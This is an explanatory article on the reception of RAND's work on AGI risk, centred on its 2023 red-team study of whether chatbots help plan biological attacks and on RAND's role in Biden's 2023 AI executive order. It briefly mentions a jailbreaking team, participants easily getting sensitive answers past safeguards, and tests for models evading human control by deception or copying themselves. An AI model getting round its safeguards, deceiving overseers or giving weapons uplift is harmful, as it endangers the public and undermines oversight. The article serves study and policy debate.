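# How RAND's work on artificial general intelligence risk was received

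## RAND's work on AGI risk and who has judged it

RAND is a nonprofit research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that studies public policy, mostly for the United States government. It is best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. Since 2022 its researchers have also written about the risks as AI systems approach or pass human ability, and its staff have advised governments on the subject. This work has both supporters and opponents, and some of its critics want opposite things from RAND.

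Much of the work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary, as does the line between AGI and superintelligence, meaning AI that far outdoes people. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper on national strategy, uses "advanced AI" to cover both. The danger at issue is catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or social collapse, including human extinction. An AI system might contribute to such harm by helping someone build a biological weapon, by unsettling relations between nuclear powers, or through loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down the system.

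### Who pays RAND and who checks its reports

RAND, short for "research and development", began as a 1946 project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. Herman Kahn, one of its nuclear strategists, argued in 1960 that a nuclear war was possible and could be won. *RAND Corporation*, by the conservative watchdog InfluenceWatch, recounts that Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* then parodied RAND as the "Bland Corporation". RAND was regularly making public calculations about mass death, and being mocked for them, some sixty years before its AI reports.

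Most of RAND's money comes from the US government. In the fiscal year to September 2025, RAND took in $426.2 million from contracts and grants, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*, and federal agencies supplied 92 percent of the part that came from American sources. RAND also runs four federally funded research centres, which are independent bodies that work only for government. The Pentagon sponsors three of them, and the Department of Homeland Security sponsors the fourth.

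Private contributions to RAND almost tripled in one year, from $32.7 million to $96.7 million, and rose from about 6 percent of its total income to about 17 percent. Donors attached restrictions to roughly three-quarters of the new money.

RAND states in its guide for the public that its topics are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests", so funders have a large say in which questions it studies. To keep funders from influencing its findings, RAND trains staff on conflicts of interest, screens projects for them and discloses who funded each published study, according to its *Research Integrity*.

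RAND publishes reports by its own employees after experts inside and outside RAND review them. The reviewers apply RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, which date from 1997 and which RAND last revised in 2022. The standards require that recommendations follow logically from findings and that authors report their assumptions, limitations and sources of support. This process differs from peer review at a scientific journal, where an editor who does not employ the author picks the referees and can reject the paper.

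That arrangement can still catch a badly designed experiment, and outside reviewers have no obvious reason to be lenient. It does less to address the complaint that RAND chose the wrong question, since a report can meet every standard of rigour and still answer a question only its sponsor cared about.

Readers can also judge a criticism better if they know what kind of document it targets. RAND publishes long research reports and shorter papers in a series named Expert Insights, which offer a perspective on a policy question. Its researchers also write magazine essays under their own names. All of these reach the public with RAND's name attached, but a reader should not expect an essay in *Foreign Affairs* to contain the kind of evidence found in a laboratory study.

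### RAND under Jason Matheny

Jason Matheny became RAND's president and chief executive in July 2022. He came from the White House, where he led policy on technology and national security. Before that, he founded a technology think tank at Georgetown University and directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, according to his OECD profile.

His interest in catastrophe began when he was working on HIV prevention in India and heard that scientists had synthesised the polio virus in a test tube. In RAND's *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022), an interview from his first summer in the job, he estimated that making a new virus from scratch costs $100,000 and developing a vaccine more than $1 billion, and said that nobody knew how to fix the imbalance. His stated priorities included preventing technological disaster, strengthening democracies against autocracies and repairing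 the role of facts in American politics.

He ended that interview by saying he hoped history would remember him for "reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or greater". Counting only the eight billion people now alive, a reduction that small would save less than one life on average. It becomes a large achievement only if one also counts the people who might live in later centuries.

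Matheny may have been modest, but this kind of calculation is familiar in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation, and many of whose members give priority to AI risk. The view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions is called longtermism, and the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch counts it among the ideas that distort debate about AI. Critics of RAND repeatedly bring up the link to EA. A former Defense Department official told Fox News Digital that Matheny had been "very deliberate about inserting personnel" who share his "AI-doomerism", and cited a speech he gave at an EA forum in 2017. George Magazine also ran the story, as *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*. The official's anonymity limits what the accusation can prove.

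Under Matheny, RAND gathered its AI work in a division named Global and Emerging Risks. Two of the division's centres matter most here:

- The Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), under Sella Nevo, studies AI together with biotechnology, and also the power needs of AI. RAND formed it on 1 October 2025 by merging the Technology and Security Policy Center with the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats, as RAND told its newsletter's readers. Older reports carry the older names.
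- The Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence, under Joel Predd, deals with what AGI would do to relations between states.

Jim Mitre led the division until January 2026, when he became RAND's chief research officer, responsible for upholding its standards "for quality and independence" (RAND, 2026). He also co-wrote two of the publications in the timeline below. Matan Chorev succeeded him at the division in March (RAND, *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director*, 2026).

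The private donors the division thanks by name include Coefficient Giving, a foundation that gives heavily to work on AI risk and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. They also include the investor Jaan Tallinn, and Founders Pledge and Effektiv Spenden, two groups that direct donations along EA lines. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy made a gift for Matheny to spend at his own discretion, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025).

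### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- **October 2023.** RAND released early findings from a red-team study, an exercise in which people play attackers to measure a danger. The question was whether AI chatbots help in planning a biological attack.
- **30 October 2023.** President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, on which RAND staff had advised.
- **December 2023.** Politico reported on RAND's part in the order and its money from Open Philanthropy. Leading members of the House Science Committee, from both parties, questioned how the federal standards agency NIST meant to choose outside partners for AI safety research, RAND among them according to press reports.
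- **January 2024.** RAND published the full results of the biological study.
- **March 2024.** The Daily Beast accused "AI doomers", RAND's leaders among them, of infiltrating Washington.
- **May 2024.** RAND published its report on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them has the model.
- **February 2025.** Mitre and Predd set out five hard problems that AGI would pose for national security.
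- **March 2025.** RAND analysts criticised a proposal that states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage rival projects.
- **May 2025.** RAND published a report on whether AI could cause human extinction.
- **July 2025.** Chorev and Predd urged officials in *Foreign Affairs* to plan for a crisis driven by AI, in an essay that appears on the institution's site as RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*.
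- **By October 2025.** Four RAND researchers, Mitre among them, described in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* six ways AI could cause a major war, and why it probably will not.
- **15 September 2026.** RAND published a US strategy for "an uncertain path to superintelligence".
- **16 November 2026.** RAND reported on 26 "Day After AGI" games, exercises in which players work through an imagined crisis. Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, covers the ones about economic disruption.

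### The judges

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Many of them think nobody yet knows how to do this for a system smarter than its makers. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Someone who believes that wants RAND to tell officials so and press for a quick policy response. They will find a report complacent if it treats extinction as one remote scenario among several.

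AI ethics scholars study the present harms of AI, such as bias, surveillance and concentrated corporate power. They would like institutions of RAND's standing to ask who is accountable for the systems already in use. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say that they take long-term risks seriously, but that extreme positions about superintelligence weaken AI governance. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only ones who can keep humanity safe from it. Both works explain why a RAND report with "AGI" in the title can annoy such readers before they reach its findings, though neither is about RAND.

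Accelerationists want AI developed faster and see most safety rules as harmful. RAND's strategy paper of September 2026 includes a fair account of their reasoning. As Clark (2026) summarises it in *Import AI 473*, they think that holding AI back is more dangerous than building it, and that markets, competition and quick iteration will produce safety as a by-product. They mostly want less research on AI risk, or at least for regulators to have less of it.

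AI companies overlap with the accelerationists but are not the same group. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used the RAND paper to criticize current American policy, which he likened to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. Anthropic promotes itself partly on safety, so Clark is not a neutral judge, but a critic of "doomers" would not expect such approval from the industry.

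Members of Congress from both parties have asked practical questions about RAND, such as who wrote a policy, who paid the people who wrote it, and whether a federal agency chose its partners by a fair process. Other security analysts, who share many of RAND's assumptions, care whether an argument about deterrence is sound and what a government can learn from a game with invented crises.

All these judgments come from letters, press articles, academic papers and forum posts, most of them written by people with strong feelings. Officials who found a RAND report useful but wrote nothing about it are missing from this record, so the number of hostile articles is a poor guide to how expert opinion divides overall.

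### Three charges and one compliment

Critics who call RAND alarmist say it makes a danger look more likely or closer than there is reason to think. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* is a clear example. It describes a group of "new age ideologues" who expect AI to become conscious and wipe out humanity, and places Matheny's RAND among them. An editor's note later corrected the article's account of RAND's role in the executive order. The charge fits some RAND publications badly, including work in which researchers conclude that AI probably will not start a major war.

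A separate complaint is that the evidence is weak, which can be true even of a calmly worded claim. An anonymous researcher on AI and biosecurity said in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an article on the influence of effective altruists, that Washington had "skipped entirely over" the research into whether there is a risk at all. RAND can answer this complaint with data, and it tried to do so in the biological study. Part of the dispute is about uplift, which means how much better people do a harmful task with an AI system than with other tools, such as the internet.

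Capture is the charge that an institution serves the aims of its funders, or of an industry, instead of the public. Critics make this charge in two ways. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with a billion dollars behind it. On that view, EA money buys hostility to AI. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes nearly the reverse complaint, that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies to oppose them. Both complaints are about EA at large, and applying either to RAND would require evidence, beyond a list of donors, that the money changed what its researchers asked or concluded.

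Commentators often praise RAND for lending institutional credibility to concerns about AGI risk. It has advised the government for more than seventy-five years and does classified research, so officials who would never read an alignment forum may see the same concern in a RAND report and pass it to their superiors. RAND's admirers and those who accuse it of capture agree that it lends this credibility, but they disagree about whether it has been careful enough with the concerns it endorses.

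## The study of AI and biological attacks: a dispute over evidence

In October 2023 three RAND researchers, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest, published an interim report on whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could help someone plan a biological attack. The report described their method and included excerpts in which a chatbot discussed dangerous pathogens with researchers posing as attackers. They had not yet published results on whether such conversations would help an attacker.

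That part of the study measures uplift, which is how much AI adds to what people could do without it. A chatbot's answer can be alarming and still add nothing, because the same facts may be on a public health website. Researchers therefore give two similar groups the same task, let only one use AI, and score the results. In October, RAND had excerpts but no scores, which left it open to a complaint about evidence, and one soon came from Congress.

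### The House letter and the question of peer review

On 14 December 2023 six leaders of the House Science Committee, three Republicans and three Democrats, wrote to the director of the standards agency NIST. President Biden had just ordered NIST to set up an AI Safety Institute, which was going to fund research by outside groups. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, quotes their view that findings in the field are "often self-referential" and often lack the improvement that comes from answering expert criticism. They asked NIST for a briefing and for openness about the grants. They also worried that NIST would fund invalid test methods and research hidden by corporate secrecy, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding*.

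The six cited RAND's October report in footnote 11 as an example of research without robust review. For their general picture of the field, they relied on AI ethics scholars, including Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, who has criticised the tests that developers use to measure AI, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, who has written about technology companies' hold over academic research. The bipartisan letter therefore presented one side's argument in a dispute among researchers. This is no reason to dismiss the argument, but the letter is poor evidence that Congress had examined RAND's work and found it wanting.

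The Politico article *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* linked RAND to the affair. NIST staff had told the committee on 2 November that the agency meant to fund two outside groups without any visible competition. Two anonymous people, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a large technology company, told Politico that RAND was one of them. The policy professional complained that people who worry about existential risk have no benchmarks. Rumman Chowdhury, co-founder of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, took the warning letter as a sign that Congress was learning "how much measurement matters". The policy professional's complaint did not fit RAND well, since Mouton's team was carrying out measurements when the letter went out.

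After the article appeared, RAND spokeswoman Erin Dick objected that the committee had misrepresented the report, according to an updated copy reposted as *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023). Dick said the report and the studies it cited had gone through the same quality checks as every RAND report, including peer review.

Dick meant RAND's own review, while the committee meant academic review. The sequel to the October report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), is an example of RAND's process. In it, Mouton, Lucas and Guest thank four outside or specialist reviewers by name. One was co-director of a RAND computing centre. Two others, an AI researcher at a social media company and a professor at Georgetown University, also held adjunct posts at RAND. Only the fourth, a former head of operational testing at the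 Pentagon, had no stated tie to RAND. A journal editor might well have picked some of the same people, but would probably have wanted more than one of the four to be independent.

Nobody caught a small error in the paper. It reports 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks in fifty years and gives the share as 0.0001 percent. The correct figure is about 0.017 percent, some 170 times higher. The error doesn't affect the conclusions, and it understates the danger rather than exaggerating it.

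NIST told Politico that it was exploring a competitive process for the reported partnership and that "no determinations have been made". It does not appear to have announced a grant to RAND afterwards. The institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Roll Call (2026) reported that in June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the center into law, but put off the question of funding. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, was one of the six who had signed the letter.

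### How RAND ran the full study

The January 2024 report includes the scores that the October report lacked. Forty-five researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, worked in fifteen teams of three. Twelve of these teams made up the main experiment.

Mouton and colleagues wrote four fictional scenarios, each with its own attacker, aim and resources, and gave each scenario to three teams. They randomly assigned one team per scenario to use only the internet, one to use the internet and a chatbot called LLM A, and one to use the internet and a different chatbot, LLM B. The four internet-only teams formed the control group. The researchers withheld the names of both models, which dated from the summer of 2023, so that readers would not draw conclusions about particular products.

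Every team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. Nobody did laboratory work.

Eight experts then scored the plans, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 (wholly unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored alone, then met for two days. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest score explained their reasons, followed by the one who had given the highest and then the others, and afterwards everyone submitted a final score. RAND calls this the Delphi method, which its researchers developed during the Cold War. Two of the eight experts worked at RAND and two had ties to Gryphon, the organisations that had supplied the players.

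The overall score is the geometric mean of the two scores, which is the square root of their product. This gives uneven plans a lower score, on the reasoning that an attacker needs both parts to work. A plan that scores 3 on both parts gets 3.0, while one that scores 5 on one part and 1 on the other gets only 2.2, although the ordinary average is 3 in both cases.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
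|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight chatbot teams averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 below the internet-only teams. The p-value for this gap was 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 times in 100. The gap was therefore not statistically significant, since the usual threshold is below 5 in 100. No plan came near the satisfactory end of the scale.

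The chat logs partly explain the scores. LLM A refused so many questions that its users went back to ordinary search engines. LLM B answered more readily, but in small pieces, and its users lost time checking its answers. Both chatbots had their safeguards on, and Mouton and colleagues note that they did not test models without safeguards.

Three further teams, outside the main comparison, show how much a plan's score depended on who wrote it. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and their plans ranked last and third from last among the fifteen written with or without a chatbot. The third team was expert at "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, and earned the highest score, 5.24. RAND attributed this to the team's diligent reading of published research, with little help from the model. Only four experts scored that plan, and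 they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

### What twelve teams can detect

The report's first key finding is that planning such an attack "currently lies beyond" the models' "capability frontier". The scores support a weaker claim, and a short calculation shows how much weaker.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It depends on how many teams there are and how much their scores vary. The four internet-only scores have a standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, of about 0.58 points. For the eight chatbot scores it is about 0.99. To find out how much the gap between the two averages would wobble if RAND reran the study with new teams, one divides each squared spread by its number of teams, adds the results and takes the square root:

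√(0.58² ÷ 4 + 0.99² ÷ 8) ≈ 0.46 points

With so few teams, the gap in plan scores has to be about 2.2 times its standard error, or roughly 1.03 points, to count as significant. If chatbots really improved plans by one full point, RAND would still have had about an even chance of reporting "no significant difference", because about half of repeated studies would measure a gap below 1.03. RAND would have missed a true gain of half a point about five times in six. The gain would have to be about 1.4 points for RAND to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

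The same numbers are consistent with chatbots doing anything from lowering the score by about 1.25 points to raising it by about 0.80. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a moderate benefit is entirely possible, and so is moderate harm to the plans.

Mouton and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0, which is true in the coin-flip sense above, but that detecting a gap of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger. They also write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Readers who stopped at the first key finding got a firmer message than the paper's conclusions support.

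Matthew Walsh makes a related criticism in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, arguing that RAND's conclusion may be overstated because the teams only wrote plans (Walsh 2024). Walsh says much the same of a study by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which people worked alone to find key pieces of information. OpenAI's researchers concluded that its GPT-4 model gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, but finding information also falls short of making anything.

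### Does the null result weaken the charge of alarmism?

The publication of the scores is evidence that RAND was not trying to frighten Washington, though weaker evidence than its defenders might like. An institution with that aim could have let the October excerpts stand and withheld the scores. RAND published them within three months of the executive order and listed the absence of a difference first among its findings. The report also quotes RAND's critics. It uses the House committee's phrase "quantitative metrics, test methods, and accountability tools" to describe what the research was meant to supply. One team remarked that the model's information was all public, and an endnote compares this to a comment by Raji, one of the scholars behind the House letter, that "this is stuff that you can literally Google and find online".

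The timing is harder to excuse. RAND published the alarming excerpts in the same month as the executive order and the reassuring comparison after the order, so anyone who formed a view of the study in October 2023 had seen only the evidence that made chatbots look dangerous. The report was labeled preliminary, and publishing a method before the results stops researchers from adjusting the method to suit what they find. But RAND could have published the method first and held the excerpts until the scores were ready.

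The null result also does not settle the committee's complaint, made a month earlier, about how the field reviews its work. A reassuring study can have too few teams and too many friendly reviewers as easily as an alarming one. Sceptics who cite the January report as proof that there is nothing to worry about are relying on the kind of evidence they had just told Congress to distrust.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, an independent review by Peppin and colleagues from the end of 2024, covers two routes to harm: language models that help with information and planning, and specialised AI tools that help design new biological material. The reviewers found that existing research was at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in method and transparency. They concluded, much as a careful reader of the RAND study would, that current models posed no immediate risk and that the field needed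 better ways to test future ones. They agreed with sceptics that the evidence was weak, and their criticism applies both to studies that found danger and to studies that found none.

### The Brent and McKelvey paper

Six months later, a paper with RAND's name on it argued the opposite. Brent and McKelvey (2025) first posted *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* in June, and RAND published the final version on December 31 under a nearly identical title. As an Expert Insights paper, it did not have to meet the standard of an experiment.

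Brent and McKelvey argue that much of what people call tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words, can be broken down into separate skills, and that a model can describe most of them. In their view, a person who learns to follow instructions, choose between options and diagnose failures has acquired a good deal of know-how without a teacher. This challenges the many safety assessments of AI that assume a chatbot cannot turn a beginner into a weapon-maker, because good laboratory work requires a lot of tacit knowledge and a chatbot can only supply words.

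They support this with the case of Anders Breivik, a Norwegian terrorist with no formal scientific training who taught himself from online sources to carry out difficult chemical work for a bomb. They also asked three models from 2024 (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) for guidance on a demanding laboratory procedure with a known virus, and judged the instructions accurate. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users and that companies should replace the tests used to argue otherwise.

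Breivik's case is strong evidence that tacit knowledge can be a weak barrier, but he made his explosives with the internet alone. If a determined amateur could do that without AI, the baseline risk is higher than people think, and the case doesn't show how much a chatbot adds to it. The analogy also assumes that making explosives is at least as hard as working with viruses. "Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk" says it is harder, which many biologists would dispute.

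The conversations show only that a model can produce correct instructions when experts ask the questions and check the answers. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice that one answer in five is wrong. Brent and McKelvey also had no control group, so they could not measure uplift, which Mouton and colleagues did try to do with a small sample. RAND's two best-known publications on this subject reach different headline conclusions, and the more alarming one has the weaker design. It also examined newer models, so both could be right about the models they tested.

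Most published opposition addresses the general view that the RAND paper clearly represents. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, reverses Brent and McKelvey's diagnosis. It argues that assessments overrate the knowledge that people can write down and underrate tacit knowledge, the joining of one stage of development to the next, and the durable organisations that weapons programmes need. On this view, expertise is the bottleneck, so governments should make it harder to acquire and need not start by regulating each new technology. Al Mauroni, who writes on defence against unconventional weapons, has a broader complaint about panic, as the title *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* suggests.

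The paper also drew support. A blogger at the University of Virginia summarised it warmly in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) and particularly liked its analysis of what "tacit" means. Scientists at SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, drew on experience to address the same subject in Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Routine handling takes days with supervision and weeks without, while diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real obstacle for beginners, but doubt that every dangerous outcome requires it. Their claim is more careful than the one in the RAND paper's title. It concerns only the barrier itself, and they left the question of how far AI lowers it for a later post.

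### Trials with people, 2025 and 2026

Two weeks after Brent and McKelvey posted their first version, a research group called Active Site opened a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the study, the largest controlled trial of its kind, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned participants to work with the internet alone, or with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block some answers. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants tried five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

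Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), so AI showed no benefit on that measure. But the people with AI succeeded more often at four of the trial's five tasks and did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (AI hinders) to 2.62 (AI helps a lot). Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

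This trial had far more participants but again lacked statistical power. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Hardly anyone in either group succeeded, which left the trial with only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It can rule out a dramatic effect but little else. Still, its design addresses several of the House committee's complaints better than RAND's study did. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. Two funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up, each had a person on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

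A second study from the same month gives almost the opposite impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners hard computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts without AI had also tried four of the question sets, and the beginners with AI beat them on three. The models often did better still on their own, so the beginners were not getting the best out of them. About 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

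This study is smaller and less tightly controlled than Active Site's. It had 57 participants in two groups, ten of whom switched between working with AI and without it, and a few found some of the test questions online. But a fourfold effect, with a lower bound of 2.6, is much too large for these flaws to explain easily. Zhang and colleagues also report that Anthropic's own trials of its Claude 4 models found notable uplift, which was one reason the company put its strongest model under stricter safeguards. Those trials had only about ten participants.

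Both studies used models from mid-2025, so the contrast comes from the tasks. Models of that generation could supply far more knowledge of biology than beginners had, and beginners could use it to answer questions. In the laboratory, that knowledge helped them start and make progress but rarely helped them finish. The RAND teams of 2023 had to produce a written plan, a task closer to answering questions than to laboratory work. A rerun with the models of 2025 probably would not reproduce their null result, and their report had warned that the result might not last.

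In November 2026, RAND helped reopen the question of whether poor manual skill or bad advice held back the beginners in the Active Site study. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at one task that begins with choosing materials, which a person can do at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, which made poor manual skill look like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had requested several options at once and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used a workable combination and a workable method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is a completion rate of 41 percent, compared with 21 percent on the old count.

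The models had often given wrong advice at that step, and the researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. So the tacit-knowledge barrier looks lower than the trial first suggested. But people who chose the right materials may have been more careful in general, in which case 41 percent overstates how well the others would have done with those materials. The researchers also come from two organisations that had already argued that the barrier is weak. And until someone runs the laboratory trial again, the effect of better advice on what people do is still a prediction.

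The trials support the sceptics about the chatbots of 2023, since nobody has shown that those models had more than a mild effect. They also support Brent and McKelvey's narrower claim that models can supply expert knowledge to beginners. Brent and McKelvey also claimed that models could already guide a motivated amateur through the laboratory work. The best evidence from mid-2025 points to a modest benefit, and they had made that claim about older models, but the trend since then is in their direction. RAND has continued to run its own tests. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that seven AI agents could take the first steps in operating specialised biological software, which could lower the expertise that an attacker needs.

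Experts at a January 2026 meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) complained that evaluations lag behind what the leading models can do, and that tacit knowledge makes biological risk hard to measure. The lag affected the Active Site trial, whose participants used models that were more than six months old by the time Hong and colleagues published. RAND has not waited for a decisive trial before proposing remedies. In August 2026 it proposed nine measures against AI-aided attacks, including controls on sensitive biological tools and data, as Axios reported in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Axios notes that some of the same tools and data are behind recent medical advances, so if the sceptics are right, the measures could hold back medicine with little gain in safety.

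The trials also leave out trained scientists, who may matter more than beginners. Participants at the January meeting distinguished between AI giving dangerous abilities to new people and AI strengthening people who already have them. Most controlled studies have measured only the first. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Trained scientists already have the laboratory skills that the Active Site beginners lacked, so a trial of beginners is a poor guide to how much AI would help them.

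## RAND's part in the 2023 executive order on AI

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the same month RAND released its excerpts of chatbots discussing pathogens. The order required AI developers to give the government any results they had on whether their models make it easier for amateurs to obtain biological weapons, the question Mouton's team was then trying to answer. RAND researchers had also helped the White House prepare the order. Politicians and journalists have since argued about how much they helped and whether they answered officials' technical questions or supplied the policy itself.

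### What the order required

Most of the argument concerns section 4, which deals with the safety of the largest AI models. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them) that were very good, or could easily be modified to be very good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The text in the Federal Register (2023) lists three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards for users.

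Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing such a model or showing an intention to. The company had to describe its training plans, state who held the model weights and how it protected them, and report the results of red-team tests. NIST was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report any testing they had done on biological weapons, on software vulnerabilities, on the use of software "to influence real or virtual events" and on whether a model could copy itself. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

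Commerce could define its own technical thresholds. In the meantime the duties applied to:

- any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- any model whose training used mainly biological sequence data, such as DNA, and took more than 10²³ operations;
- any cluster in a single data centre, with fast links between its machines, that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

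Dividing the first number by the last gives a million seconds, so a cluster at the threshold would need about twelve days, at full theoretical speed, to train a model at the threshold. Real clusters run well below that speed, so a month is more realistic. At full speed, the same cluster could pass the biological threshold in about 17 minutes.

Section 4.2 imposed reporting duties but gave Commerce no power to stop a company from training or releasing a model, even if its test results were worrying.

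Biden issued the order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Republicans objected almost at once. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said it was inconsistent to use emergency powers on AI but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023).

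### RAND's proposals to Congress

Jason Matheny had been recommending something similar since the spring. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), his testimony to a Senate committee on 8 March, he suggested that the government consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for. Six weeks later, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), his testimony to a subcommittee on military cybersecurity, he recommended that the Pentagon use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. His sample thresholds were 1,000 AI chips, 10²⁷ bit operations and 100 billion parameters. By June, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he had changed the figure for a training run to 10²⁶ operations, the number that Biden's order used four months later.

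On 19 September, Jeff Alstott testified before a Senate subcommittee. He directed RAND's centre for technology and security policy and had worked on technology at the White House. Senator Ted Cruz later based his case against RAND on the six recommendations in Alstott's *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023).

Alstott supported them by telling the senators that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics". RAND's own experiment, published four months later, did not confirm this claim. "Assisting" can cover many kinds of help, and according to a footnote to the testimony, Alstott spoke for himself and not for RAND. Still, he stated the danger as fact before his colleagues had finished their experiment on it.

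### Help on request, or a policy of RAND's own

Outside experts can contribute to a government order by working out the details of a policy or by proposing it. Officials might decide to make companies report large training runs, then ask RAND what threshold would catch only the biggest. Or RAND might suggest the rule to an official who had never considered it. RAND might write some of the text in either case, so helping to draft the order would not mean RAND had proposed the rule.

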